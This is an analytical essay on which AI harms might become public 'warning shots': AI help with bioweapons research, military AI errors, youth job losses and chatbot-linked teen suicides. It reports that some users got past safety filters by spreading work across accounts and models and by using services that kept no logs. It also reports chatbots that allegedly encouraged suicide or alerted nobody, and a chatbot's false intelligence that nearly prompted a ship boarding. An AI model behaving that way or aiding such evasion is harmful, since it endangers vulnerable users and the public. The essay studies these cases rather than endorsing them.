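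Another researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. The filters kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave only limited, mostly clerical help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus for a reseller's customer. Its filters let this through because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The other two cases concerned toxins, which can also lead to medicines.

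None of these is clearly a foiled attempt. Anthropic says it does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same experiments could help people prepare for a pandemic. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber may know more than he can say, but the published facts support Anthropic's caution better than his certainty.

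Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions because naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them, so outsiders cannot check the report. The National (2026) quoted a user on X complaining that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The timing gave sceptics another reason for doubt. Two days after the report came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI and a ban on using it to make biological weapons, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. A company with a policy to promote has a motive to publish alarming cases. The cases may still be true, but a company without such a policy will often find it easier to stay silent.

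### How long earlier events stayed hidden

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have exposed a breach. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police removed hospital records. American intelligence suspected the military site within a year, but some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had led the region's Communist Party at the time of the leak, admitted that the military was to blame. Meselson's team then investigated and showed in 1994 that most of the victims had been downwind of the site that day. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and autopsy notes hidden from the authorities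 for more than a decade.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the better model for a foiled attempt. In the summer of 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the group had used a harmless strain. Neighbours complained about the smell and officials took a sample of the liquid, but nobody recognised it as an attack. The authorities learned of the attack only after the group released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Laboratory tests on the stored sample confirmed it several years later. If officials had identified the anthrax in the sample in 1993, the police would have had about twenty months to stop the group before the subway attack.

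In 1977 an influenza strain that had been absent for about twenty years reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Scientists soon found that it was almost identical to strains from around 1950, which is very hard to explain unless someone had kept the virus in a freezer. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied that it had come from a laboratory. Many researchers now suspect a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, but after 49 years nobody has shown which it was or where it happened.

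The official admission about Sverdlovsk took thirteen years and came only after the Soviet government fell. The authorities learned of the anthrax in Tokyo after about two years, and the 1977 case remains open. These delays may understate how long such events stay hidden, because known cases exclude any that were never discovered. But AI companies may be worse at keeping secrets than the Soviet state was. Current and former employees of AI companies gave the Journal its account of the ChatGPT conversations within about a year.

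### Tracing an outbreak to AI

People would notice an outbreak before long, but they could miss AI's part in it. MIRI's researchers give several reasons why, some stronger than others.

People often never agree on where a pandemic came from. The origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza are both unresolved, and even a striking genetic clue did not identify the source of the 1977 strain. Some attacks are easier to recognize. The anthrax posted to American journalists and senators in 2001 was clearly sent on purpose, but finding the culprit was much harder. The FBI took until 2008 to name a suspect, who had just died, and a scientific panel later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US advisory group, still thinks the country is "not fully ready" to attribute the next biological attack, according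 to a November digest from Homeland Security News Wire.

MIRI also argues that a pathogen made with AI's help might look no different from a natural one. This is convincing if AI only gave advice, because advice leaves no mark on the organism. It is less certain if a specialised AI tool designed part of the genetic code, since such designs might share recognisable patterns. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can tell natural pathogens from AI-engineered ones, but a company's claim about its own product is weak evidence.

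The remaining evidence is the chat records, but MIRI points out that a company may delete all conversations except those its filters flag as dangerous. If the filters failed to stop the misuse, they may also have failed to flag it. Anthropic's cases support this. The platform behind the first case used a service that kept no record of conversations, and the filters did not block the smallpox-related application at all. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and companies' models, as the platform in the first case partly did, so that no single company would see the whole project.

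Police can also look for evidence outside the company, on a suspect's phone and computer. After a soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police announced within a week that he had used ChatGPT to plan it. They could do so because they knew at once who he was. After an outbreak, investigators might have no suspect for years, and the records could be gone by then.

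MIRI also expects that a company might conceal the misuse and that competent attackers would avoid models that companies monitor. OpenAI's silence about its users makes concealment plausible, although the leaks to the Journal suggest that the misuse would not always stay secret. The evidence on whether attackers would avoid monitored models is mixed. The researchers Anthropic caught went to great trouble to reach American models, presumably because those models were better than the alternatives. But Anthropic could only catch people who used Claude, so its report would miss anyone careful enough to download a model and run it privately.

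Suppose investigators must show that people caused the outbreak, find out who, recover the records, and establish that AI's help mattered. If each step had a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, they would complete all four about 6% of the time. The first two steps are probably the hardest for a disease that spreads, and the last two become much easier once there is a suspect.

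Users on X blamed AI for the grounding of American flights within hours, and many people would blame it for an outbreak without waiting for investigators. Widespread suspicion might meet MIRI's attribution criterion even if nobody proved it. The closest precedent is the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which split the public largely along political lines.

### How much AI helps today

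The best public evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic code. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Neither group received instructions for the experiments.

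The main measure was completing all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did, no meaningful difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that gap could be due to chance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

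Only nine people finished, so the trial cannot rule out that AI doubled a beginner's chances, but it makes a much larger effect unlikely, at least for models from mid-2025. A follow-up analysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, listed in the same Homeland Security News Wire digest, found that the models had often given wrong advice. This suggests that bad advice was part of the problem, although some people had taken the trial's result as proof that laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot cannot teach. Better models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

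Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, sees a more immediate danger in organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff, because AI amplifies their expertise. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that today's chatbots add relatively little risk, but that models trained directly on genetic data could change this. In August 2026, scientists announced that they had used AI to create viruses that had never existed in nature.

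AI companies set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. For biology there are roughly two, one for helping beginners make known weapons and one for helping experts make new or worse ones. OpenAI warned in July 2025 that its ChatGPT Agent might help novices create biological threats (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). The company rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer but lowered the rating in the autumn, although employees kept finding troubling answers (The Decoder, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*).

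Anthropic has moved the other way. It judged its 2025 models to be clearly below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it conceded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. In September it said it could no longer give its current models the assurance it had given about its 2025 models, and had therefore restricted a wide range of biological questions on Fable 5. Because companies make these judgements about their own products, their admissions of doubt deserve more weight than their reassurances.

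### What the law requires companies to report

In the United States, no federal law makes AI companies report users who seek biological weapons. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Misuse counts only if a catastrophic risk has already caused harm, so a foiled plot would not have to be reported. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. A bill introduced in the House in June 2026 would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents that involve biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats, according to the Turkish site DonanımHaber, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The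 bill could cover near-misses, but the reports would go to the department and not necessarily to the public.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The law defines these by actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to health, and confidentiality rules limit what the office can publish. Britain has no equivalent law for AI companies, but its terrorism law makes it a crime to withhold information from the police that might help prevent an attack. This could apply to a company's staff, but only the police would receive their report.

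The rules for laboratories are stronger. British and EU employers must tell the authorities about incidents that could have released an organism capable of causing severe illness, even if nothing escaped. American laboratories must report the loss or release of any organism on a federal list of dangerous ones, though a newly designed organism might not be on the list. None of these rules requires laboratories to report whether AI was involved in the work. The regulator, and even the newspapers, could therefore learn of an accident without anyone connecting it with AI.

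Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require developers to disclose risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. Until a law requires this, public records will mostly depend on press reports. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) is an AI-written summary of the ChatGPT case in an international database of AI incidents. The summary appeared around the time of the Journal's report.

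A plausible first case is a foiled attempt like the alleged Indian plot, or one that an AI company notices and stops:

- Visibility: low. Most cases would end with a banned account or a closed file. If a company or a court published the details, as Anthropic did, this would rise to medium, and an actual outbreak would make it high.
- Attribution: medium. The chat records would show that someone had used AI, but people would blame the plotter at least as much and argue about whether the answers helped. For an outbreak this would fall to low unless police quickly found a suspect.
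- Emotional resonance: medium. Disease frightens people more than almost any other hazard, but a plot that failed leaves no victims, and many would treat it as proof that the safeguards worked. An outbreak would raise this to high.

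## Military incidents involving AI

A military strike may lead the news for weeks while AI's role in it stays secret, whereas a foiled biological plot can stay hidden altogether.

In an *autonomous attack*, a weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that target. In a *misled decision*, a person acts on a wrong AI output, for example when a commander bombs a house that software marked as a barracks. These events worry people because nobody was properly in control or because the AI was wrong. A *show of superiority* causes worry because the AI works, giving one country's forces such an obvious advantage, in battle or in an exercise, that a rival is alarmed.

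### Weapons that choose their own targets

The case most often cited as the first autonomous attack comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 forces loyal to the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries explosives and destroys itself in the attack. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

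The panel did not establish that a drone had hunted people by itself, although headlines soon reported that one had. It described what the drones could do without a data link, but not how any particular Kargu-2 had flown, and an operator can also steer one by hand. Nor did it say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, denied that its drone attacks without an operator's command, though it had an obvious reason to. An autonomous attack is plausible, but probably nobody can prove it now, because a drone that explodes destroys its own records.

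Much older weapons come closer to the definition. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system, whose software could identify and engage targets with little human input, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March it classified a British Tornado as a missile flying towards the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the crew had only been told to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

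Patriot made much the same mistake in both cases, but its crew was misled into firing on the Tornado, while the attack on the F/A-18 was arguably autonomous. Few people outside the armed forces saw either as a warning about machines. Patriot followed fixed rules, and most coverage treated the deaths as friendly fire, which was already familiar in war.

Autonomous attacks may now be routine. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, reported in September 2026 that Russia and Ukraine had spent the past few months introducing drones that choose their own targets when they lose radio contact with their pilots. Attacks like the one newspapers reported in 2021 have probably happened many times since, but there is no agreed date for the first, and it is hard to tell which deaths they caused.

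### The Chinese ship

The clearest misled decision is a near-miss. On 18 September 2026 CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that American forces had prepared that spring, during the war with Iran, to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Retellings of their story give this sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
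2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated in the military, where officers treated it as ordinary intelligence and began preparing an operation.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

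The formatting may have mattered as much as the original mistake. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* pointed out that commanders are used to trusting documents in that format. Someone reading a chatbot's answer might have asked where it came from, but readers of a finished report had little reason to.

Accounts differ on how close the US military came to boarding the Chinese ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* cites four sources for the move to intercept, but only two each for the armed boarding party and the airborne aircraft. Ynet credits all four with every detail, which makes the evidence look stronger. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says officials had "launched an operation", whereas The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led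 U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* stresses that they stopped it before anything happened on the water. Both can be true if the aircraft had taken off but the boarding party had not.

Later reports also made the supposed cargo sound more dangerous. CNN described components of a weapons programme, which could mean industrial parts. The New Republic called them nuclear weapons materials, and the headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* included the phrase "nuclear arms on board". CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying and, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, did not say where it was going.

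These articles all rely on CNN's anonymous sources, so they don't independently confirm the story. Only one source said that the report "almost started a war". An armed boarding would have caused a serious crisis, but a similar dispute in 1993 ended without fighting. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients. China demanded an apology and didn't get one. The *Yinhe* case also gives a good argument to anyone who doubts AI's importance in the 2026 incident, because analysts made that mistake without a chatbot.

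AI could still make such mistakes more common by making reports quicker to produce. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used the Pentagon's own AI platform within five months. As a hypothetical example, if analysts wrote 1,000 AI-assisted reports a month, one in 500 contained a dangerous error, and checks caught 90% of those errors, one would get through every five months on average. If better models halved the error rate but analysts wrote ten times as many reports, one would get through every month.

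The public learned of the incident about three to six months after it happened, and only because people who knew about it talked to reporters. A Pentagon official told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. People could also see the incident as a sign that the system worked. The Maritime Executive concluded that because officials caught the error in time, it was "merely a misuse of resources".

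### Strikes that killed civilians

In the American attack that opened the 2026 war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school in the town of Minab killed 150 people, according to Reason. The strike is public knowledge, but AI's part in it is much harder to establish.

The American military used an AI system to select more than 1,000 targets in that opening attack, and some journalists at first suspected that it had chosen the school. According to Reason, leaks have since suggested that human negligence was a major cause and that officials ignored warnings. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian navy. Three senior Democratic senators wrote to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*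 notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this.

More than one of these explanations could be true. If the map was old, an AI system could have worked as designed and still marked a school as a naval building. In that case, someone failed to update the map, someone else approved the target, and the software may have left people less time to notice the mistake. Whether that makes Minab an AI incident depends on whether a slower process would have caught the error, and outsiders can't check that without the records.

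The best evidence linking AI to civilian deaths concerns an earlier strike. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that Israeli officers had used an AI tool for analysing intercepted calls to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in Gaza, in October 2023. The strike killed him and, according to Airwars, a group that counts civilian casualties, more than 125 civilians. AI-assisted targeting contributed to these deaths, but the AI apparently gave useful information and people decided how many bystanders they were prepared to kill, so the decision was not a misled one.

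In *NAZA*, a documentary shown at the Venice film festival in September 2026, Israeli intelligence officers testify that they used AI to find and kill Palestinians, including civilians. The Israeli military denies the allegations and is investigating the leak of classified material to the film-makers. The officers had direct knowledge, but viewers cannot inspect the systems they describe.

Neither the Minab school incident nor the ship incident works as a warning about AI. The school incident had identifiable victims, but there is no agreement on AI's role in it. Everyone accepted that the chatbot in the ship incident was wrong, but there were no victims. An event with both identifiable victims and an undisputed AI error would be a much more powerful warning than either, but so far the dispute over AI's role has kept any event from having both.

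### Secrecy, blame and habit

Classification can delay news of an incident and also hide whose system was involved. CNN could not establish whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government, so no particular company had to explain the failure. Other military near-misses have stayed secret for much longer. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and the incident became widely known only in the 1990s.

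When the facts do come out, people can easily blame an individual. The military chain of command is meant to make someone responsible, and an analyst who passes on a chatbot's guess looks plainly careless. Csernatoni argues that humans may remain formally responsible while their practical ability to understand and intervene is split among operators, AI models, private companies and public authorities. Blaming the last person in the chain is often fair, but it draws attention away from the system that gave them the wrong answer and little time to question it. When an armed drone or robot is involved, people may blame its manufacturer and overlook the companies developing the AI.

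Reason blames governments, arguing that the danger lies in how they use AI, not in AI itself. According to Ynet, CNN similarly presented the ship as a more immediate danger than AI going out of control. Both readings of these cases are reasonable, but they make military incidents a poor warning about rogue agents, because the decisions of the people giving the orders are enough to explain what happened.

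The war in Ukraine shows how quickly people get used to unmanned weapons. Small drones that chase individual soldiers were shocking at first, and videos of them are now commonplace. Ukrainian forces have carried out assaults using only robots, during which Russian soldiers surrendered to machines, and in April 2026 they captured a position with unmanned systems alone. The press covered these events largely as defence-industry news, partly because each step was only slightly stranger than the last. Many Western audiences were also less alarmed because they sympathise with Ukraine, which announced these achievements, and they might have reacted with much more horror if Russia had sent the robots first.

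### Why success creates demand

MIRI's researchers doubt that military use of AI would turn people against AI, even if everyone noticed it. When AI helps an army find targets faster, its government sees a large benefit and no obvious downside. If a rival catches up, the government wants to regain its lead. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, and people who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers will want their own army to have robots too.

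MIRI thinks a show of military superiority is likely to begin with software, since AI may become superhuman at programming before it can design better hardware. One drone with AI-written software might defeat ten with the best earlier software, or get through defences that had seemed secure. MIRI expects any backlash to come mainly from governments that have fallen behind and whose intelligence services are good enough to discover this.

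China's reaction to AlphaGo is a rough precedent, although AlphaGo only played a board game. The program, built by Google-owned DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. Chinese military strategists studied the 2016 match as a sign of how machines might one day outthink commanders. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The match was not the plan's only cause, but the alarm it caused did not lead to calls for restraint.

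The response to the ship also supports MIRI, because prominent critics did not demand less AI even after a failure. The three senators asked for investigations by inspectors general, public findings and stronger standards for intelligence work, but said that AI has appropriate uses in analysis. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a strategy to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, the government briefly banned the company, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. A shock would have to overcome this political commitment to military AI as well as the usual indifference.

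### Armed robots at home

The argument from military success depends on the machines protecting the people watching. If a government used armed robots against its own citizens, viewers could imagine themselves as targets. MIRI's researchers accept that footage of an armed robot confronting a person would be visceral, and that decades of films have prepared audiences to see such a confrontation on their own streets as crossing a threshold.

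There is some evidence that public revulsion can change policy. In November 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill people in extreme emergencies. After protests and national publicity, the board reversed the decision a week later, before any robot had hurt anyone. In 2021 New York's police ended their trial of an unarmed robot dog after a public outcry.

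Neither reaction proves that revulsion would last or spread to AI. New York's police brought robot dogs back in 2023. In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had just murdered five officers, which led to little more than a brief debate. Police have also dropped tear gas on crowds from drones, including on protesting Indian farmers in 2024, without lasting consequences. People seem to care a good deal about who the target is. Peaceful protesters in a wealthy democracy would probably get more sympathy than a gunman, but a government that planned to use armed robots would have good reason to use them first on someone the public feared.

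People operated all of these machines by remote control, so opponents could object to the robots without having any view on AI. If a robot chose by itself whom to shoot in a crowd, objecting to the robot would also mean objecting to its AI. Investigators could also question the company and the police department in open court, which is rarely possible after a battlefield incident.

The ratings assume a plausible first case like Minab, in which a strike kills many civilians and reporters learn that AI may have helped to choose the target:

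- Visibility: high. The deaths would be major news in many countries within days, although the reports about AI might come weeks later. A near-miss like the one with the Chinese ship would rate medium, because the public hears of it late and only through a leak.
- Attribution: low. The records would be classified, and most people would blame the commanders or the government that ordered the strike. If officials admitted that a chatbot had been wrong, as CNN's sources did about the ship, this would rise to medium.
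- Emotional resonance: high. Dead children have names and photographs, and strangers grieve for them. The ship would rate medium, since a war that did not happen is frightening but leaves nobody to mourn.

Armed robots firing on a country's own protesters would rate high for visibility and emotional resonance. Attribution would be medium if people operated the robots and high if the robots chose whom to shoot.

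## Job losses and other harms without a single moment

The strike on the school in Minab was an *acute harm* with a known date, whereas a *diffuse harm* builds up over time, with no single date. Air pollution kills far more people each year than aircraft crashes, but hardly any of the deaths it causes make the news. The diffuse harms people expect from AI include lost jobs, the steadily worsening propaganda in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, and damage to the mental health of people who talk to chatbots for hours a day.

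A warning shot is an event, so a diffuse harm can't be one, but it can produce events such as a mass layoff or a death that leads to a lawsuit. These work as warnings only if people connect them with the slow harm that caused them.

### How people get used to a slow harm

People mostly judge a change against the recent past. If each step is small, it looks unremarkable beside the one before, and the new level eventually becomes the standard for judging the next.

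Suppose AI raised American unemployment by 0.1 percentage points every month, starting from 4.1% in October 2026. After four years the rate would be 8.9%, not far below the 10% peak after the 2008 financial crisis. No single month's figure would cause alarm, because the official survey can't reliably detect a monthly change smaller than about 0.2 points.

The baseline also moves because new people arrive. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so overlooked earlier losses. Each year's graduates could likewise treat the job market they enter as normal, since they never knew the old one.

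The best evidence of habituation that I would trust on a large scale concerns the weather.

Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and reported in 2019 that people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. But the mood of their posts did not recover, so the weather still bothered them. If the same is true of jobs, discontent could build up for years without making headlines.

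### What has happened to young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a study from August 2025, is the most cited evidence that AI is already affecting jobs. It used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in each month. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

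Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other 60% it grew by about 10%. The exposed group is 19% smaller than if it had kept pace (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so AI has not caused mass displacement.

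The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by about a third of a percentage point a month, which is fast for a labour market but has never been news on a particular day.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a shorter account of the findings, they point out that the gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, and that it is largest where people have AI do a task for them rather than help them do it. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between occupations predate ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do.

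The most direct challenge is *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which blames remote work. Junior staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, so they are worth less to an employer whose staff work from home. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77), so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

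Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Analyzed separately, AI and remote work each predicted a drop of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires from low-exposure to high-exposure occupations. When they analyzed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

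Two other studies also find little sign that AI is harming workers. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University (2026). Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no spike in graduate unemployment, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

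The payroll gap and normal graduate unemployment can both be real, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't working in an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed either. The cause is less clear. ChatGPT can't have caused anything that began in early 2022, before its release, so remote work or a general slowdown in hiring probably explains part of the decline. But remote work is a weaker explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026, because most of the shift to it was over by 2025, when Lambert and Schindler's data end. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that the gap persists when they control for remote work. AI could plausibly account for anything from a small part of the decline to most of it.

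### Why people blame AI anyway

In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement because of it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the survey, which has not yet been peer-reviewed.

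Fear is much more common. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The two polls asked different questions a year apart, but the large gap suggests that the fear comes mostly from what people hear and expect rather than from their own experience.

To attribute job losses to AI, economists need to know what would have happened without it, and there is no record of why an employer never advertised a job. Other people don't need that standard of proof to blame AI. Applicants who send out a hundred applications and hear nothing know that chatbots can now do much of the work they trained for, and they may also read that AI is to blame. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) said that AI was "increasingly driving" the loss of entry-level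 roles, which is a stronger claim than Brynjolfsson and colleagues make.

Employers encourage the belief too. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, tracks the job cuts that American companies announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026 companies attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, 28% of the month's total, and they had attributed 142,393 to it since January, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report. The firm's Andy Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

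A company's stated reason for cutting jobs is weak evidence of the cause, because blaming AI lets it present the cuts as modernisation rather than as a sign of poor sales. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, without replacing anyone with it. Andrew Tran, a product designer who lost his job when Meta laid off 8,000 people, told CBS News that he didn't think AI had directly replaced him (*AI job cuts are rising*, 2026). By the end of November, total announced cuts were down 41% on the previous year (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), so AI accounts for a growing share of a shrinking total.

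Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that "AI" has become a convenient scapegoat for anxieties with more complicated causes, and that talk of an unstoppable machine benefits the companies that sell it. They may be right about the causes, but a harm can serve as a warning shot if people believe AI caused it, and that belief is already widespread.

### How a slow harm gets a date

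Smoking had killed people for decades before 11 January 1964, when the US Surgeon General published a report linking cigarettes to lung cancer. Deaths had not suddenly increased, but the report gave newspapers and legislators a specific event to respond to. The next year, Congress required warnings on cigarette packets.

A mass layoff that a company attributes to AI can do the same for job loss, because it involves a specific company, a number and people willing to be interviewed. Weak hiring lacks these details, and CBS News notes that it draws less attention because companies rarely announce it. The most visible part of the harm is therefore probably not the largest. People who look only at layoffs would see mostly experienced staff at large firms and miss the young people who were never hired.

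A strike also has a date, and strikers make demands. In May 2023 about 11,500 Hollywood film and television writers began a 148-day strike, mainly over pay but also over AI. The contract they won prevents studios from requiring writers to use AI or from treating its output as a writer's work. This was one of the first large labour disputes to win limits on AI, but the limits protect writers from their employers and do not restrict how anyone builds AI systems.

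Court cases take longer, but they can put a private loss on the public record. The lawsuits over teenagers who died after long exchanges with chatbots are the best test so far of whether a diffuse harm can become a warning shot.

### The chatbot cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Raine's "misuse" of the product.

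More families followed. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026. They say that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and it alerted nobody. "I was asleep in the same house, yet it didn't wake anyone up," his mother said in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

No court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Garcia case and several others, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). Suicide rarely has a single cause, so attribution is uncertain here too. But unlike unsuccessful job applicants, the families have transcripts that anyone can read and judge.

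Companies and legislators acted before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. New York's first law on AI companions took effect that month, requiring operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California passed a similar law in October 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill at the same time.

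Newsom accepted much tougher rules a year later. On 10 September 2026 he signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which requires companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York followed on 28 October with a law that, from January 2027, bars chatbots from flattering minors, claiming to have feelings or encouraging them to keep secrets. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that the bill's supporters cited cases in which chatbots had allegedly pushed teenagers towards suicide. Georgia, Oregon and Washington have also passed laws.

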